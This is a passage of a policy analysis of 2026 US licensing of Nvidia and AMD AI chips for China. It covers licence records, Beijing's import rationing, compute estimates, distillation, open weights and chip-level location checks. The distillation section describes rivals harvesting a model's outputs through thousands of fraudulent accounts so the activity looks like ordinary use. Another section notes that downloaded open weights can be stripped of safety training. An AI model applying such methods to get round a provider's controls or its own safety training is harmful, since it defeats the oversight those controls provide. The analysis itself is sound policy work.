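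The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out those conditions and took effect on 15 January. The bureau had previously applied a presumption of denial, refusing a licence unless the applicant could show a strong reason to grant one. It would now decide each application on its merits.

The new policy covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The MI325X scores about 20,900, just under the limit, which suggests that BIS set the limit to fit chips it had already chosen.

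Several of the terms resemble those in nuclear agreements.

| Term of the chip rule | Nearest nuclear term | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| No use by the military or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons | Promise of peaceful use | The exporter gives the assurance, and the Chinese government promises nothing |
| The buyer screens remote users, and the exporter lists those from China and seven other places | Safeguards accounting | No inspector has a right to visit |
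| A buyer that rents out computing may not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS approval | Consent right over plutonium made in supplied fuel | Copies of a model are far easier to hide |
| Exports to China may not exceed 50 per cent of the same product's American sales | Early limits on uranium for research reactors | The limit rises with American sales |
| An independent American laboratory tests samples from every shipment | Measuring enrichment before delivery | The test confirms what the chip is, not what the buyer does with it |
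| The exporter describes the buyer's physical security | Adequate physical security | Much the same purpose |

The rule on trained models is the closest parallel, because it covers what customers make with the chips as well as the chips. But it is harder to enforce than limits on plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, because someone can copy a model's weights over a network in hours and BIS might never find out.

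BIS says it will routinely check exporters' statements by any method it thinks appropriate, but the rule gives it no right to enter a Chinese data centre. The rule also has no take-back term, no right of return and no means of disabling chips after a breach. BIS can only refuse the next licence, which matters only if the buyer still wants more chips.

The volume cap applies to each chip separately. If American customers have bought 2 million of a chip since its launch, up to 1 million can go to China, and every new chip that qualifies adds to the total. The cap therefore cannot hold China's computing power to a fixed share of America's, which was the aim of the House Select Committee's proposed 10 per cent limit.

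Exporters must also show that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. This requirement addresses the complaint that every chip sold to China is one an American company could have used. It has little to do with China's conduct, and nuclear agreements have no clear equivalent.

The 25 per cent charge comes from a separate proclamation, not the BIS rule. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Trump imposed the charge as a tariff on imports, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) explains that the tariff applies to chips not intended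 for use in the United States.

The BIS rule makes that tariff hard to avoid. TSMC manufactures the H200 in Taiwan, but the laboratory must test it in the United States, so the chips incur the duty before they leave for China. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules this out. The duty on a chip with an import value of $25,000 would be $6,250.

The tariff raises money but places no condition on the buyer. It may weaken American leverage, because a government that earns revenue from a trade has one more reason not to stop it. If Nvidia passes on the cost, the tariff also makes Huawei's chips slightly more competitive.

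### Licences, deliveries and the stock in Hong Kong

Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered about 2 million H200s by January 2026. That month China blocked the chips at customs. About two weeks later it conditionally cleared three of its largest internet companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, to buy more than 400,000 in total. By May the chips had not shipped. Lutnick said Beijing would not let companies buy them because it wanted to keep their investment focused on domestic industry. The Next Web reported that Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that "very few" had reached China or Hong Kong.

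That committee later published the licensing records, which are normally confidential. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS approved about a quarter of them, or 879,868 chips (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026).

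EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists some of the approvals. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to the search company Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. AMD could sell 75,000 each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, and to DiDi and Kuaishou. The Next Web reports a limit of 75,000 per licence, but ByteDance and Tencent could buy 150,000 each by using both suppliers.

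The committee objected that Alibaba and Tencent were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Inquisitr also names Baidu and BYD, and notes that the Pentagon listed some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. The January rule bans sales to military users, but BIS uses its own definition of that term, which companies on the Pentagon's list do not automatically meet.

The records, dated 11 May 2026, list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped", so they show only what Washington allowed. The main figures measure different things and come from different months.

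| Measure | Chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered | about 2 million | January 2026 |
| H200s that Beijing conditionally cleared for three companies | more than 400,000 | January 2026 |
| Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS approved | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| H200s that Beijing might approve in total | fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 |
| H200s that each of several companies obtained | about 10,000 | second half of 2026 |
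| H200s held in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | November 2026 |

The last three figures come from a Reuters report that AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter gave Reuters the Hong Kong figure. One person said several internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips.

Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in China in the quarter to 25 October. Its outlook for the quarter had assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips there. The sales made up about 2 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion.

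These figures are hard to reconcile. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy between 80,000 and 96,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost at least $15 billion. The AMD approvals named above total 300,000 chips, which leaves licences for at most about 580,000 Nvidia chips, fewer than the reported stock in Hong Kong. BIS may have approved more after May, Nvidia or its partners may not yet have sold some of the chips, or some may have arrived without a licence. The two people may also have overestimated the stock, since 600,000 is the least certain of the published figures.

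On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to the Reuters account in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's restrictions are an obvious possible reason, but the company may have wanted to reduce its political risk at home. Huang had resigned the week before, after allegations that included an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and American politicians were asking how Nvidia's chips reached China.

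Huang was back as chief executive when the Senate Banking Committee questioned him on 3 December. In his written statement, he described new compliance roles and accepted that no company could stop smuggling alone. He did not mention the H200 licences or any plan to resume shipments. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records hostility from both parties. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, wanted the door "slammed shut" if advanced chips were going to China, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting profit before national security. Even if Beijing opened its market, Chinese buyers would have good reason to doubt that the supply would last.

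### How Beijing rations foreign chips

Beijing restricts purchases of American AI chips but has not banned them completely. In July, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne. The companies were to favour Chinese processors for inference, which means running finished models.

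This division suits what Chinese chips can do. Training a large model ties thousands of chips together for weeks, so a slow connection or a software fault can hold up the whole job. Inference consists of many separate requests, and weaker chips can handle a good share of them. Demand for inference also grows with the number of users. By reserving that demand for domestic chip makers, Beijing gives them regular orders and gives programmers a reason to learn Huawei's software.

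Beijing also exerts control by restricting where companies keep the chips. The Next Web reports that Beijing told companies to keep H200s outside the mainland but allowed them to send the chips to Hong Kong. Engineers on the mainland can use computers there remotely. AsiaOne reports that some chips have also entered the mainland, so it is unclear where the batches of 10,000 ended up.

Hong Kong is one of the few places where a delivery of H200s can satisfy both governments. American export rules treat it as part of China, so a licence for China can cover a delivery there, while Chinese customs treats it as outside the mainland. A Chinese company that wanted H200s for a data centre in Malaysia would still face a presumption of denial under the January rule.

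It is less obvious how keeping the chips in Hong Kong protects Huawei, since a company that trains its models there needs fewer Chinese chips at home. Beijing probably benefits mainly from controlling how many chips it admits. It can let them in when companies badly need them and hold them back as domestic output grows.

In terms of the leverage formula, China is accepting some loss now to shorten R, the time it needs to replace Nvidia. The chips in Hong Kong could also add to S, its stocks. By computing power alone, 600,000 H200s equal about 790,000 of Huawei's 910C, its main AI chip in 2025. That is close to the higher estimates of Huawei's total AI chip output that year. If the stock exists and the companies can use it, a halt in new deliveries would hurt them much less at first.

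Chinese companies want more chips than Beijing lets them have. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

The companies also ordered a weaker card, the RTX PRO 5500, which Nvidia can export under the American limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent alone ordered more than 3 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, reports that Chinese companies together ordered more than 6 million, while Nvidia could supply at most 3 million worldwide in 2027.

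The orders probably overstate demand. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 per cent of them, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards if the orders total 3 million. A buyer that expects to receive a tenth of its order has good reason to order more than it needs, as power companies did when American uranium enrichment ran short in 1974.

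Even so, Chinese companies' attitude has changed markedly. Kwon notes that they had avoided the RTX Pro 6000D, which performs about as well as the new card, because they thought it too expensive. The 6000D's price in China has since doubled. The companies plan to use the new card mostly for inference, which Beijing wants to reserve for Chinese chips. Nvidia does not expect commercial deliveries before early 2027, so Beijing has not yet had to decide how many to let in.

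### What Chinese chip makers can supply

Chinese makers have taken a large share of their home market but cannot yet meet its demand. The market researcher IDC estimated that they supplied about 41 per cent of the roughly 4 million AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025. Huawei shipped about 800,000, roughly half of the Chinese makers' total, followed by Alibaba's chip division with about 265,000.

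IDC still put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at about 55 per cent for 2025, but Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips has all but disappeared. The two claims may be compatible, because IDC's full-year count includes H20s that Nvidia sold before the April restriction and may include cards that Huang would not call data-centre chips.

Firm figures for Chinese chip output in 2026 are scarce. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million processor dies for its whole Ascend range. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each 910C combines two, so 1.6 million dies would make fewer than 1.6 million finished chips.

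Memory may limit China's output of AI chips more than processors do. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. South Korean companies make most of it. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, but Huawei had already built up a stock.

In September 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million memory stacks in 2026. Each of Huawei's 910C chips uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for only about 250,000 chips, far below Huawei's plan. Huawei has since been developing its own memory, and CXMT may have done better than expected. The high price of H200 servers suggests that the shortage has continued, although strong demand for AI and a worldwide memory shortage have raised prices elsewhere too.

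Chinese chips also still lag behind American ones in quality. The American H200, which first shipped in 2024, performs about a third more calculations per second than Huawei's 910C and has 50% more memory bandwidth. Under Huawei's published plan, its next series, the Ascend 950, would perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, around half the H200's speed. The version due at the end of 2026 would have a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with the H200's 4,800.

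Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of the 910C and can outperform Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system, but it needs about four times the power. China can supply the extra power more easily than most countries because it can build power stations quickly. Its manufacturers still have to make all 384 chips, and they lack the most advanced chipmaking machines.

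These limits help explain why Beijing rations American chips instead of banning them. A ban would slow China's best AI companies, while unrestricted imports would take away customers that Chinese chip makers need as their output grows.

### Three explanations for Beijing's refusal

Critics of export controls argue that Washington created this problem itself. Huang says Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips before the controls. Private companies saw little reason to help a weaker Chinese supplier improve. After October 2022 they could no longer count on the best American chips, and the H20 ban showed that they could lose the substitutes too. Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, had more than 40 times as much revenue in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier.

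On this view, the sales of 2025 and 2026 came too late to restore confidence. Huang still argues that restrictions help Huawei because they could give it a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). But Beijing itself protected the market in 2026, when Washington had licensed hundreds of thousands of American chips for sale in China.

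A second explanation is that China wanted to replace foreign chips anyway. It set up a national investment fund for chip making in 2014. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, set a target of 70 per cent self-sufficiency in core components and materials within ten years. The AI chip company Cambricon was founded in 2016, and Huawei and Baidu announced AI chips in 2018. In 2019 Beijing ordered government offices to replace foreign computers and software, although American companies could still sell to them. France and West Germany had similarly paid for their own uranium enrichment while American fuel was cheap.

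China wanted its own chip industry before the 2022 controls, but this does not show that it would have succeeded without them. By 2022 China had subsidised chips for eight years, and its companies still overwhelmingly chose Nvidia. Some of its earlier steps may also have been reactions to American pressure, which began when the United States cut off ZTE in April 2018. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips six months later, but it must have begun designing them before the cut-off.

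The third explanation is that Beijing was holding out for something better. Chinese negotiators reportedly asked the United States in 2025 to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which would have helped Huawei make more chips. Trump had already gone from offering the H20 to offering the H200 within five months, so Beijing had some reason to think that refusing one offer might bring a better one. In January 2026, China took about two weeks to go from blocking the H200 to conditionally clearing more than 400,000 of the chips. Domestic output cannot have changed much in that time, so either the talks with Washington influenced the decision or Chinese officials disagreed among themselves.

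Bargaining explains why China changed direction, but not why it treated training and inference separately. A government that only wanted concessions could hold back every chip until it got them, without steering companies towards Chinese chips for particular work. American officials also came to believe that Beijing was protecting its industry. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that Sacks had described China as "rejecting" the H200, and Lutnick cited industrial policy as the reason in May. Both men had promoted the sales as a way to keep China dependent, so they had little to gain from saying this. However, they could not see Beijing's private discussions, and blaming China also deflected blame from their own policy.

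The most likely account combines the first two explanations. The Chinese government already wanted independence, and American controls led private companies to put money and engineers into it. Once customers and factories depended on those companies, Beijing had an industry to protect, and renewed American sales threatened it. Bargaining probably affected the timing and size of some approvals.

Spending records from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could change that judgement, because they would show whether the companies began moving work to Chinese chips before October 2022 or only afterwards. A sharp rise in spending on Chinese chips after that date would support the critics of controls, especially if companies spent much less on replacing foreign products that Washington had never restricted.

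Future import approvals would help show whether Beijing is protecting Huawei or bargaining with Washington. If it is protecting Huawei, approvals for American chips should fall as Huawei gets more memory and makes more chips, whatever happens in trade talks. If it is bargaining, approvals should rise after American concessions, even when Chinese chips are plentiful. The RTX PRO 5500 may provide an early test in 2027, since companies want the card for work that Huawei's chips can also do.

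To test the dependence argument fairly, the United States would have to offer good chips on stable terms for several years, so that Chinese companies could plan around them. Instead it changed the terms repeatedly within 20 months. China's refusal shows that this approach did not work. A steadier offer might have kept more companies on Nvidia's software, but Beijing would still have decided how many chips they could import.

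## How much capability the chips and models hand over

An H200 provides the same computing power whether its buyer will always need Nvidia or plans to replace Nvidia's chips next year. Compute also adds up across chips, so a seller that withholds its best chip can still give China a great deal of computing power by selling enough older ones, though Beijing's import limits have kept the numbers down so far.

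### What each chip can do

Processing speed is the main limit on how fast a chip can train a model. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, often limits how fast the chip can run one. Power use limits how many chips a data centre can hold.

A chip's quoted speed depends partly on the length of the numbers it uses, because shorter numbers make calculations faster but rounding errors larger. Sellers also often quote speeds that assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the quoted speed. Nvidia lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board* gives 990 trillion without it, which is the better guide to most work. All speeds below exclude sparsity.

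| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 8-bit speed | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 4.0 | 400 W |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 700 W, or 1,275 W with its share of a server |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | about 2,250 | 4,500 | 8.0 | about 1,890 W with its share of a server |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 19.2 | 2,500 W with its share of a data centre |
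| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 | about 1,500 | 3.2 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | – | 1,000 | 4.0 | – |

The H20 figures come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, and the figures for Rubin, Nvidia's current generation, come from Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the 910C's 16-bit speed and bandwidth. Xu (2025) announced the 950DT's specifications in a keynote for Huawei, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*.

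Huawei's 950DT has less raw speed than the 910C it follows. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, thinks Huawei probably shrank the silicon to get more working chips from its Chinese manufacturer. The 950DT has more bandwidth and handles short number formats the 910C lacked, so it will do better on some work than its raw speed suggests.

The H20 comes much closer to the H200 in memory bandwidth than in processing speed, which helps it when running a model. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each word or part of a word the model writes. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them about 57 times a second and an H200 about 69 times, so a single user would notice little difference. The H200's advantage grows when it serves many users at once, because the processor then does more calculation each time it reads the weights. According to ChinaTalk's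 *Ban the H20*, the H20 could produce up to 20 per cent more text per second than the H100, which has a much faster processor but less bandwidth.

Newer chips also do more with the same electricity. A 100-megawatt data centre could run at most 78,000 H200s, even if it used no electricity for cooling. Nvidia's figures imply that a Rubin data centre of that size could do about four and a half times as much 8-bit calculation as those H200s. Huawei is further behind, since each calculation on its CloudMatrix system takes roughly 2.4 times as much electricity as on Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system.

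### How long a training run takes

A simple formula gives the time needed to train a model:

training time = total operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

Outside researchers estimate that training the largest models of 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H200 performs about 10^15 operations a second at top speed, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The share of top speed that a chip reaches in practice is called utilisation, and 40 per cent is reasonable for a well-run cluster. At that rate, ten thousand H200s do 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second and would need 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years, to complete a training run of that size. With 600,000 chips, the size of the reported stock in Hong Kong, the run would take about 24 days.

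The same formula shows how far using more chips can make up for using older ones. With 100,000 chips, the run would take 36 days on Rubin, 145 on the H200, 185 on the 910C and 977 on the H20. A laboratory with 400,000 H200s could therefore finish as quickly as one with 100,000 Rubins, though it would need far more space and power.

This idealised calculation assumes that one developer controls all the chips, connects them in a single network and loses no time to breakdowns. In practice, 600,000 H200s would need about 765 megawatts before cooling, and several rival companies would probably share them. A company with the 75,000 chips on one Nvidia licence would need 193 days rather than 24. Utilisation also tends to fall as a cluster grows, and at 20 per cent utilisation the 24 days would become 48. But these corrections are small beside the 60-fold difference between 10,000 chips and 600,000,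 so the number of chips sold matters more than small differences in their quality.

### Research and running models at scale

Developers need compute for more than the final training run. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that OpenAI spent most of its compute in 2024 on research, not on training or running its public models. Researchers try many designs at small scale before committing to one at large scale, and a laboratory with more chips can test more designs.

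A country also needs chips to run its models after training them. In a hypothetical example, a server with eight H200s runs 100 copies of an AI agent at once, each working on its own task. If their owner obtained the large model's weights some other way, the 10,000 chips that would take four years to train it could instead run 125,000 copies of it. Some copies might serve customers, while others might look for flaws in foreign software. Limits that cover only training would not restrict running models, for which even the H20 was well suited.

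### How far H200 sales would narrow the gap

The most detailed estimate appeared just before the announcement of December 2025. Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, a study for the Institute for Progress, a Washington research organisation, considered only compute made in 2026. Without exports or smuggling, they expected the United States to gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unlimited H200 sales, its advantage would fall to between 1.3 and 4 times if American companies kept to 8-bit calculation, and to between 2.1 and 6.7 times if they made full use of Blackwell's faster 4-bit mode. (The study's summary puts the lowest figure at 1.2.)

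These ranges depend heavily on how much China would buy. Khan and colleagues assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much as they would have on Blackwell chips and get about 70 per cent of the compute, and that Beijing would add up to $15 billion in subsidies. They also allowed for some smuggled Blackwells and, in some scenarios, for factories moving production from American orders to Chinese ones. They did not expect Beijing to restrict a chip that no Chinese company could match, but it did, so the scenarios with the largest sales have not happened.

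Khan and colleagues' estimate of the extra cost of using older chips is less sensitive to such assumptions. They calculate that a Chinese laboratory could match an American training cluster with H200s for about 50 per cent more. It would need 2.25 times as many servers as an American laboratory using B300s. Each H200 server costs a little over half as much to rent, so the total server bill is 23 per cent higher, but the extra servers also need their own switches, cables and power. Networking makes up 19 per cent of the American cluster's cost and energy 10 per cent, so the whole H200 cluster costs about 45 per cent more.

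A government that wanted the result badly enough could accept that penalty. It would be about fivefold if American developers learned to train entirely in 4-bit numbers, which none was known to be doing in late 2025. Nvidia's Rubin chips have since raised the penalty further. Nvidia projects that a large model would need a quarter as many Rubin chips as Blackwell chips, although this is the seller's own forecast for a favourable kind of model.

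Nvidia also advertised Blackwell as 30 times better than the H200 at running models. The Institute for Progress study divides that figure by 2 for the different number formats, by 3.5 for a poorly connected set of H200s, and by 2.5 for the H200's lower price, leaving an advantage of about 1.7 times. The networking adjustment is the weakest because it relies on a way of connecting H200s that Nvidia no longer seems to sell. Without it, industry experts put Blackwell's advantage at 2.5 to 5 times for typical large models.

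Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's own output to equal 23 million H100s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts Huawei at about 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026, even on the generous assumption that Huawei makes two million chips. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, so each one sold to China adds the equivalent of one H100 to its supply.

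| H200s added in a year | Huawei's output plus the H200s, in H100 equivalents | Nvidia's output as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 million | 26 |
| 600,000, the reported stock in Hong Kong | 1.48 million | 16 |
| 1 million | 1.88 million | 12 |
| 2 million | 2.88 million | 8 |

The January rule could allow China to buy at most one million chips, according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimate of 900,000. Without limits, China would probably buy close to two million in a year, according to Carnegie, which cites the Institute for Progress.

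The table leaves out chips from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and others, as well as everything installed before 2026, and not all of Nvidia's output goes to American companies. It still shows the rough scale. Sales up to the limit would roughly double China's new supply and halve the American advantage, which would still be large.

That advantage would also be secure for some years if Epoch is right about memory. Epoch expects Huawei to run out of foreign high-bandwidth memory in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Such a severe shortage would make each imported chip more valuable to China, so judging the sales by their share of Nvidia's production would understate the concession.

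### The claim that China has enough already

Huang told Patel that China's power supply and its ability to combine weaker chips made controls pointless. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman quote another of his remarks, that "China is right behind us". They agree that Chinese hardware has improved quickly, but point out that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia.

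The companies' behaviour also suggests a shortage. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, and according to Epoch it went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang had a reason to want the bans lifted, but he would have had little reason to complain if DeepSeek had plenty of compute.

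Huang has a better case if "enough" means enough to follow the leaders. Egan (2025), in the CNAS report *Global Compute and National Security*, notes that DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 a little over four months after o1's release. Egan also cites research that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 5 × 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, and 10,000 H200s could train it in six months instead of four years. Even a developer with few chips would therefore eventually match today's models, although the leaders will have better ones by then.

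The value of withholding chips depends on which use the United States fears. Refusing to sell the H200 would not stop China from building a dangerous military or cyber tool that needs only a few thousand chips, because China already has that many. But another million chips would matter a great deal if the danger is that China builds a much stronger model first, or runs millions of copies of one. Huang's claim is plausible for the first danger and weak for the second, which is closer to what Amodei had in mind.

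### Hosted models and distillation

A developer can easily withdraw hosted access, but it can't take back the answers its models have already given. OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

In distillation, a developer can train its own model on many thousands of those answers, or ask the strong model to grade the weaker one's work. This looks much like ordinary use to the provider, especially if the developer spreads the questions over many accounts.

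OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each reply averaged 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and cost $15 per million tokens, the replies would have cost about $480,000 in total, far less than it costs to train a leading model.

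In its fullest reply, a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained the base model behind R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it had collected included many answers written by OpenAI's models. That is possible, since such text is all over the internet, but it does not address the later accusations. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because the American companies hold the account records and have a commercial interest in tighter rules on their Chinese competitors. Egan reports that many people believe R1 drew on OpenAI's know-how, but mentions gossip at Silicon Valley parties as another way DeepSeek could have acquired it.

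How much ability a weaker model gains from a stronger one depends on the task and on the weaker model. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues tested early imitations of ChatGPT. Human judges rated about 70 per cent of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on harder tests of knowledge and reasoning, the imitations had closed little of the gap with ChatGPT, because they had mostly copied its style.

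DeepSeek got much stronger results in its own experiments with R1 in 2025. The company trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1 itself. When DeepSeek gave the same starting model extensive practice without R1's solutions, it solved only 47 per cent.

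The two results are compatible because the smaller models had already learned a good deal of mathematics by 2025, and they learned how to use it from the worked solutions. But DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning, while American companies usually hide most of their models' reasoning from customers, so a foreign developer would probably gain less from each example. Distillation doesn't remove the need for chips, since the developer still has to train and run the new model. It mainly lets a follower do less research and catch up sooner, and a follower with more chips can make better use of what it has copied.

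### The permanence of open weights

Open weights give away more than distillation does, because the user gets the whole model. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove safety training and adapt the model to new tasks. The developer may not learn of this, and has little practical power to enforce a licence against a user in another country's army.

Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back. The model was small and already old, so the practical harm was probably slight. Meta would be equally unable to take back a much better model, which could do more harm.

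Once a developer releases a capability, it is permanent, but the advantage it gives may fade. A model that finds flaws in today's software will find fewer once programmers have repaired them. A developer worried about such a model can therefore benefit from delaying its release, as long as others use the time to prepare.

American open models give China less additional capability than they once did, because Chinese companies now publish many of the best open models. This makes the chips more important, since a buyer can now get a capable model without American permission but still needs hardware to run it.

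### Why a chip is not like reactor fuel

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium. The comparison works for counting and tracking chips, but not for what a buyer can do with them after delivery. A buyer would have to enrich low-enriched uranium further before using it in a weapon, but could use chips for dangerous computing as delivered.

The lack of an enrichment plant is almost the only thing that stops a buyer from turning reactor fuel into bomb material. Making enough material for one bomb takes about 1,800 units of enrichment work starting from fuel enriched to 4 per cent, compared with 5,400 starting from natural uranium. The fuel required contains less than 4 per cent of the uranium in one yearly reload of a large reactor. A country with reactor fuel and its own enrichment plant is therefore much closer to a bomb than one with the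 plant alone.

A chip also needs a capable model and skilled people before it is dangerous, but China already has both, so the United States cannot keep the chips harmless by withholding either. The owner of a cluster can switch it from online shopping to cyberattacks by loading different software, without a new building, and can switch it back before an inspector arrives. There is therefore no equivalent of the "timely warning" that American law sought from nuclear safeguards.

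Because it goes on working after deliveries stop, an AI chip is more like India's CIRUS reactor than like fuel.

### Location checks and limits built into chips

Some researchers hope to return some control to the seller by building it into the chip. The simplest proposal is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message must have come from within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but cannot make it seem closer, unless someone extracts the key and answers from another machine.

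Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed optional location software for its customers, so at least a basic version is feasible. Hendrycks and colleagues want such a feature in chip firmware, mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. It could expose a shipment meant for Malaysia that ended up in Shanghai. It would be less able to distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen, because the two are so close that a signal's round-trip time differs by about 0.3 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays could hide. More importantly, a location check doesn't limit what a lawful Chinese buyer does with a chip at its declared location.

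Limiting how buyers use the chips would require further controls. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a separate security processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that could report on the chip's work or block work that broke agreed rules. For example, it could stop the chip from joining a cluster above a certain size, which would hinder large training runs. A rule against harmful use of a finished model would be much harder to write, because the calculations behind a cyberattack look much like those behind ordinary programming.

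An operating licence that expired unless the seller renewed it would change the relationship most. In the earlier invented example, a cut-off of new chips cost the buyer $20 million a month, for an expected loss of $360 million. If the installed chips also stopped working, the monthly loss might be $100 million. With one month left on the licence and the other figures unchanged, the expected loss would rise to $1.75 billion. The chip would resemble reactor fuel, because its owner would need something from the seller every month.

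China would be unlikely to accept it for the same reason, since it already suspected a back door in the H20. Aarne and Petrie recognise this problem and suggest that rival countries could design the security processor together, or that each could supply one of two processors that must agree before the chip runs. Both ideas assume enough co-operation to make export controls less necessary.

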